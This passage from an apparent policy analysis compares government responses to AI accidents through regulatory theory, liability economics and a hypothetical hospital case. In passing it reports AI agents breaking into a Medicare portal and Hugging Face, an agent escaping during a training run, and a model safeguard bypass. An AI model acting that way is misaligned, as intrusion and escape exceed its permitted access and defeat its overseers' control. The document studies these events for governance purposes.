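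Borrás and Edler suggest that governments use roles to coordinate their departments, which is probably also the best use for them after an accident. In a case like the Medicare break-in, the agency that owns the server would be the guarantor, responsible for securing it and restoring the service. The new regulator would be the watchdog, and the AI Safety Institute could observe how similar models behave elsewhere. If officials drew up this plan before an accident, they would also find any job that nobody had been assigned to do. They would still have to decide what the regulator should do to the developer.

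### Whether the roles were ever meant for this

Borrás and Edler present the roles as an "intermediary step" in planning long-term change, not as a way to select a response, so it would be unfair to fault the roles for failing to do that.

That is a good defence of the paper, but it doesn't show that officials would choose better if they first named the state's role. Naming a role is worth doing only if it makes choosing a response easier. It does narrow the choice slightly, since a government that wants to be a gatekeeper won't accept a fine as enough. But it leaves open most of what officials argue about, including how many users to cut off, on what evidence, and for how long.

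Officials also cannot always choose a role before they choose an instrument. Ofcom had no general power over images that people made privately in the Grok app, so it could not decide to be the watchdog there and then pick an instrument. Florida's attorney general wanted to control access to new models but had only consumer law and the courts. In both cases officials had to start from their powers, which then determined their role. A government planning over ten years can give itself new powers to suit the role it wants, but after an accident it mostly has to use those it already has.

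### Hood's tools of government

If powers come first, a classification of powers might do better than a classification of roles. The political scientist Christopher Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, sorted the tools that governments use by the resource behind them. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary by a public-policy association, gives the four resources:

- *Nodality*: a position at the centre of information networks.
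- *Authority*: the legal or official power to command or prohibit.
- *Treasure*: money and other things that a government can exchange.
- *Organisation*: its own people, skills, buildings and technology.

Hood also separates tools that gather information from tools that change behaviour. The next table sorts the same responses this way, in plainer words, and splits three of them because they used more than one tool.

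| Resource | To gather information | To change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The data regulator's monitoring | Ofcom's talks with xAI |
| Authority | Ofcom's investigation of X; the FTC's demands; Australia's planned reporting duty | The blocks on Grok; the EU ban; Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits; Florida's motion; Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk; the Commerce order; Australia's planned penalties; Cruise's suspension; Cruise's fines |
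| Money | None | Hiring xAI; ending purchases from Anthropic |
| Organisation | None | None |

Hood's scheme solves some of the problems with the roles. It puts the FTC's demands and the Cruise fines in different categories, although both fall under the watchdog role. It separates Ofcom's formal investigation of X from its talks with xAI, where it had to rely on persuasion. In the exclusion of Anthropic, it separates the Defense Department's freedom to spend its money elsewhere from its disputed authority to label the company a risk, which was the distinction that mattered in court.

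The empty cells suggest further options. A government could use money to gather information by paying researchers who report a way around a model's safeguards. It could also use its own organisation, as the Commerce Department did when its testing body examined the safeguards on Fable 5.

But one cell contains nine of the fourteen responses, as many as the mitigator covers. It includes both a fine for a false report and an order that removed a product from users worldwide. Governments mostly use authority when they want a company to stop doing something, so this classification is weakest for the hardest decisions.

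Raine's case is missing from the table and was almost missing from the roles. Howlett's *What Is a Policy Instrument?* (2005) helps to place it. He defines policy instruments as techniques that use state authority or consciously limit it, so a deliberate decision to leave deaths to private litigation would count as one. Leaving chatbot deaths to the courts by default was hardly such a decision. Howlett also describes a spectrum, developed with a colleague, that runs from voluntary arrangements with minimal state involvement to direct provision by the state. Private litigation would be near the voluntary end but not at it, because a court can compel a company to produce evidence and pay.

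Howlett acknowledges that describing the available instruments is only the first step towards advising policymakers on which to choose. He adds that several instruments can often serve the same goal, and that governments usually combine them. Florida's case illustrates both points, since the state is asking a judge for something that a licensing system could have provided, and it also wants damages and penalties.

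Hood's tools can also be hard to tell apart in practice. The chapter *All tools are informational now* (2022) argues that the people a tool targets have to hear about it and interpret it, so the differences between tools may be smaller than they look. For example, the American government's request to OpenAI in June 2026 used only information in Hood's terms, but the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier probably gave the request some of the force of authority.

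Hood's scheme also loses the main advantage of the roles. IPPA notes that the scheme treats government as a "black box" and covers only how government interacts with society. It therefore counts the Defense Department and the Commerce Department as one actor with one set of tools. It does the same with Australia's investment ministers and the agency whose server OpenAI's agent entered. A government that sorted its responses only by this scheme would have a fairly clear list of its powers, but the list would not show when the people using those powers had conflicting interests.

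## Criteria that distinguish between the responses

Roles and tools both describe what governments do. To choose between responses, officials also need to ask six questions about the event itself.

- *Is the harm continuing?* If it is, only direct intervention or the company's own action can stop it quickly. If it has ended, a shutdown protects people only if the same thing could happen again.
- *How certain is the cause?* This matters more for awarding damages than for suspending a product.
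- *How reversible are the harm and the order?* Officials can lift a mistaken suspension but cannot undo a death. An order can do irreversible damage too, for example if hospitals depend on the system.
- *Does anyone have the legal power to act?* Without it, officials have to persuade the company or go to court.
- *Who holds the information?* If the developer holds most of it, officials need an early investigation with the power to demand evidence.
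- *Can the responsible party pay?* If it can't, a lawsuit will leave most victims without compensation, and the threat of one will do little to make the company careful.

Economists have studied the last two questions for decades, mainly to decide how to prevent accidents. Their work also applies after an accident, because each response affects what companies expect to happen after the next one.

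### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares letting victims sue after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand. The choice depends on four conditions:

1. *Knowledge*: liability works better if companies understand the risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
2. *Ability to pay*: rules work better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
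3. *Chance of a lawsuit*: rules work better if victims may never sue, perhaps because they don't know who harmed them.
4. *Administrative cost*: liability is usually cheaper, because courts are needed only after an accident while inspectors have to work all the time.

By these tests, a death like Adam Raine's is better suited to a lawsuit than many other AI harms, because his family knew about the conversations and OpenAI can afford to pay. Break-ins by AI agents are less well suited, because victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for almost two months. The fourth condition also supports liability less than usual, since there are only a few frontier developers to inspect.

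Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about the risks, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

#### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a precaution that removed the whole risk for $0.5 billion would be worth its cost to society.

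But a developer worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.1 billion, and it will not spend $0.5 billion to avoid it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $50 billion. Even a developer worth $100 billion would refuse if it expected victims to win only 40% of the time, because its expected loss would then be $0.4 billion.

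The largest developers are worth far more than this, so they could pay for many serious accidents, but not the worst ones. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, more than ten times the value Florida put on OpenAI in its complaint. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once a company faces bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

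In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can partly solve this problem. In one of his examples, a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion in damage can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the remaining expected loss.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total for the developer | Total for society |
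|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, where taking care is no defence, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence law, the developer would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted it as reasonable care, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million.

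Ramakrishnan is right that negligence liability also encourages the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. The developer has only $100 million at stake even if it does nothing, so it won't spend $200 million to escape liability. Society would need a rule that requires the programme and a regulator that knows the programme exists.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused far more, the court would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond the victim's loss. These would reflect the harm that the developer risked but that no court could make it pay for if it happened.

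In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil gives the example of an AI agent that deceives and coerces patients into joining a risky drug trial. A few hundred people fall ill and sue. Their injuries are serious in themselves, and they also show that the developer released a system it did not control.

Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity and a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected deaths from these risks are about 8,000 and 100. At $10 million per expected death, the developer would owe about $81 billion, spread over the cases that courts can hear. Weil would put more of it on cases where preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

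Almost all of that sum comes from the estimate for extinction. If the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was one in a billion, the total would fall to about $1.1 billion. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He also argues that writing good safety rules requires even more knowledge, since officials must know how large a risk is and what would reduce it.

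Weil accepts several other objections. There may be too few near misses, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he worries that companies might eliminate small, visible failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. American courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed the victim's loss. Weil doubts that judges will change the malice or recklessness requirement, though state legislatures could.

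Ramakrishnan raises the more practical problem that liability can discourage companies from looking for risks and disclosing them. Weil's proposal could make this worse, since a search like the one that uncovered the Medicare break-in could then lead to claims for billions. Legislators who adopted the proposal should also require developers to search for such incidents and report them.

Near-miss damages also need a victim who can sue. They could apply to the Hugging Face break-in, where a company suffered an intrusion, but not to the safeguard bypass in Fable 5, which had not injured anyone. Officials could not easily introduce them after an accident either, because they are meant to change what developers do beforehand.

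In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. He would also make insurance compulsory, so that a cautious insurer has to approve the risk as well. He says policies currently stop at about $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His case is good for accidents that leave a solvent company and a functioning court. For anything larger, his proposal depends on estimates that few governments should rely on as their main protection.

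### Starting with persuasion

Regulators often start with a mild response and escalate if the company doesn't comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) calls this the *enforcement pyramid*. The agency first tries to persuade the company to comply, and the pyramid is widest at the base because agencies do most of their work at this stage. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and as a last resort revokes it. The agency moves back down the pyramid when the company cooperates.

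Ayres and Braithwaite give two main reasons for starting with mild measures. Inspectors learn more when they arrive as friendly advisers than when they arrive as police. Companies also cooperate more readily when they know the agency can get tougher gradually. An agency whose only power is drastic is in a weak position, because companies expect it never to use that power. American officials have a similar problem with frontier AI, because they have few options between a polite request and an export order.

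Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation, such as the White House Accord. The next step is *enforced self-regulation*, in which companies write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. California's SB 53 comes close to this. The state can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework first.

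The enforcement pyramid works well for a nursing home that keeps poor records, because an inspector can return next month and try a stronger measure, but it fits poorly when the first failure could kill thousands. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) notes that potentially catastrophic risks may require an agency to go straight to the pyramid's higher levels. Braithwaite's online summary of responsive regulation describes starting low as a presumption, which leaves room for such an exception.

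Officials using the pyramid also respond mainly to how a company behaves, whereas the danger depends on its system. OpenAI was fairly cooperative after July, yet one of its agents escaped again in September. An uncooperative company may have a harmless product. Officials should therefore decide how fast and how firmly to contain the system based on the danger, and separately set the penalty based on the company's conduct.

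Keeping emergency orders separate from punishment may make it easier to return to persuasion. Baldwin and Black warn that tough sanctions can damage the relationship that cooperation depends on. An emergency order that explicitly blames nobody should do less damage than one that looks like a punishment.

### The cases compared

The table applies the six criteria to the main cases and adds Cruise for comparison. Its entries describe what officials knew or reasonably believed when they chose their main response, and several involve judgement.

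| Case and main response | Harm continuing? | Cause | Reversible? | Clear power to stop it? | Who held most of the evidence? | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images: blocks, investigations, lawsuits | Yes | Clear | Harm: hardly. Blocks: yes | Varied by country | xAI and X, though many images were public | Probably |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT: lawsuits | Disputed | Disputed | Harm: no. Court limits: mostly | Not without a court | OpenAI | Yes, for individual claims |
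| Grok's antisemitic posts: one buyer hired xAI, another held back | No | Clear, by xAI's account | Harm: partly. Buying decision: yes | Yes, over the government's own use | xAI | Not at issue |
| Anthropic's contract dispute: exclusion | No harm | None to find | Exclusion: yes in law, at a cost | Over purchases, yes; over the wider bans, no | Both sides | Not at issue |
| Fable 5: export order | None reported, but officials feared it | Bypass shown, danger disputed | Feared harm: perhaps not. Order: mostly | Doubtful | Anthropic, Amazon and the government | Not at issue |
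| Hugging Face: inquiries and voluntary pauses | No, but it could recur | Agents identified, reasons debated | Harm: partly. No order made | None clear | OpenAI | Yes |
| Medicare portal: review and planned laws | No, but it could recur | Agent identified | Harm: mostly. No order made | None clear | OpenAI | Yes |
| Cruise: permit suspension and fines | Danger continued | Mostly clear | Harm: no. Suspension: yes | Yes | Cruise | Yes |

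The responses differ most clearly by whether the harm or danger was continuing. Officials ordered a halt to a system when they thought people were still at risk, as with Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, Fable 5 and Cruise. They relied on inquiries or planned new rules when the event was over, as with Hugging Face and Medicare.

The chatbot deaths are the clearest exception. ChatGPT remained on sale, so any danger could continue, but the cause of the deaths was in dispute and no federal agency had a clear power to restrict the product. Florida asked a judge to restrict it instead.

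Legal authority explains less of the difference between the responses than one might expect. The Commerce Department acted on doubtful authority, while Ofcom could have asked a court to block X but did not. Companies' ability to pay explains almost nothing in these cases, because the losses were small compared with their wealth. In a disaster, ability to pay could matter more than any other criterion in the table except whether people were still dying.

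The table also shows how often officials depended on the company for facts. Even a government that prefers not to intervene should therefore secure evidence early. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. This modest step kept later investigations and lawsuits possible.

### Fable 5 and the Hugging Face break-in

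The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, although nobody had reported any harm from them. After OpenAI's agents carried out a real intrusion in July, the government relied on inquiries and voluntary commitments. Legal authority, continuing danger and politics could each help explain why the responses differed.

#### Legal authority

An export order controls who may receive a technology, so it suits a product on sale better than an internal test. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the prototype, but American employees could have continued the test.

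This explains only part of the restraint in July, because Commerce had acted a month earlier despite weak legal authority.

#### Perceived continuing danger

In June, officials believed that people could remove the safeguards from a model that was already public. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that the commerce secretary warned in a letter that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the model. OpenAI had already stopped the test by the time it disclosed its role in the break-in, so an order could only have prevented a restart.

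This explanation fits the timing best, but the danger returned when another agent escaped in September, and Washington is not known to have issued an order then either. OpenAI itself again stopped the training run, so officials may have thought an order would add little.

The enforcement pyramid suggests a related explanation, that the government escalated after persuasion failed. This fits the officials' account, in which Anthropic refused to withdraw the models. Anthropic's side says it had only 90 minutes, and if so, the government hardly tried persuasion.

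#### Politics

Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reports that the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and had agreed a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work. Officials may therefore have had reason to treat OpenAI more gently.

Two facts make politics less convincing as the main explanation. First, the government also got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers." Second, no new order is known to have followed the discovery that Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests, even though the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement. If officials mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, the intrusions gave them a much better excuse than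 the June bypass.

Politics could still have affected smaller choices, such as how much warning Anthropic got or how long the order lasted. The public evidence cannot settle this because it doesn't show whether Commerce considered an order in July, what OpenAI told officials privately, or whether another company would have received more time in June. Comparing the two events cannot isolate one cause either, because they differed in the company, the kind of deployment and the type of danger. Commerce's internal records from both weeks would help much more.

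The best single explanation is that the government believed the danger was continuing, and the fit of export law is a supporting one. Even if that fear was sincere, it would not by itself make the June order proportionate.

### An order of decisions

After a serious accident, officials can work through five decisions:

1. *Contain* the danger.
2. *Preserve* the evidence.
3. *Investigate* the cause and any breach of the law.
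4. *Compensate* the victims.
5. *Change the rules* if the existing ones were inadequate.

The stages can overlap, and evidence in particular needs protection within minutes. But a later stage should not delay an earlier one. A minister should not wait for a new law before stopping a dangerous system, or let a dispute over compensation hold up the investigation.

Imagine that 90 patients die over one weekend in March 2029 after 14 hospitals give them too much of a blood-thinning drug. All 14 use an agent that sets doses, which a small software company built on a large developer's frontier model. The agent runs in 300 hospitals. That Friday, the developer updated the model and the drug's manufacturer changed how it labels the concentration. One hospital has also found signs of an intruder.

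#### Contain

On Sunday night, officials don't know the cause. They estimate that if the agent is to blame, leaving it on will kill another 40 patients a day. If they turn it off, staff will have to check prescriptions by hand and will miss some dangerous combinations, which officials estimate will kill four patients a day.

Switching the agent off saves lives on balance if the chance that it is to blame exceeds 10%, since 10% of 40 deaths a day is four, the number that switching it off would cause. The model was updated the day before the deaths, so officials could hardly put the chance lower than that. They should suspend the agent's control over doses and leave its other functions running, if the software company can separate them. If switching it off would cause 20 deaths a day, the threshold would be 50% and the decision much harder.

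#### Preserve and investigate

The order should require the developer to keep both versions of the model, the software company to keep its logs, and the hospitals to keep the records in their drug pumps. They should do this before anyone installs a repair, but without delaying the suspension.

Investigators can then run the old and new models on the same patient records, with the old and new drug labels. If only the new model makes the error, whichever label it reads, the update is probably to blame. If both models fail only with the new label, the problem is probably in how the agent reads labels. Server logs should show whether an intruder changed anything. If the health ministry bought the agent, the ministry should give evidence but not lead the inquiry.

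#### Compensate and change the rules

The government can make early payments to the families and recover the money later from whoever was responsible. At $10 million per death, the total would be $900 million. The large developer could pay that, but the small software company probably couldn't, so if families relied on lawsuits alone, their compensation would depend on which company the inquiry found responsible.

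Permanent rules should come last, because each cause needs a different remedy. If a bad update caused the harm, developers should test changes in a few hospitals first. A confusing label would require a common format, and an intrusion would require better security. Until investigators know the cause, ministers could require a pharmacist to approve every dose of certain drugs, under a rule with an expiry date.

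#### Where officials would still disagree

One official might suspend only the dosing agent, while another might suspend every medical product built on the same model, because the update could have damaged those too. The broader suspension would prevent more deaths if the update was to blame, but would disrupt many safe products if it wasn't.

They might also disagree about how much weight to give the four deaths a day, which the calculation treats as equal to those the agent causes. An official who thinks a government is more responsible for deaths caused by its own order than for deaths it knowingly allows would want stronger evidence before suspending the agent.

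If two weeks of testing failed to reproduce the error, some officials would restore the agent with extra checks, because patients were still dying without it. Others would keep it off until someone could explain the first 90 deaths.

Prosecutors might object if investigators promise engineers not to use their statements against them. The promise could lead engineers to explain honestly within days what happened, which could protect patients elsewhere. It could also make it harder to convict a manager who had ignored a warning.
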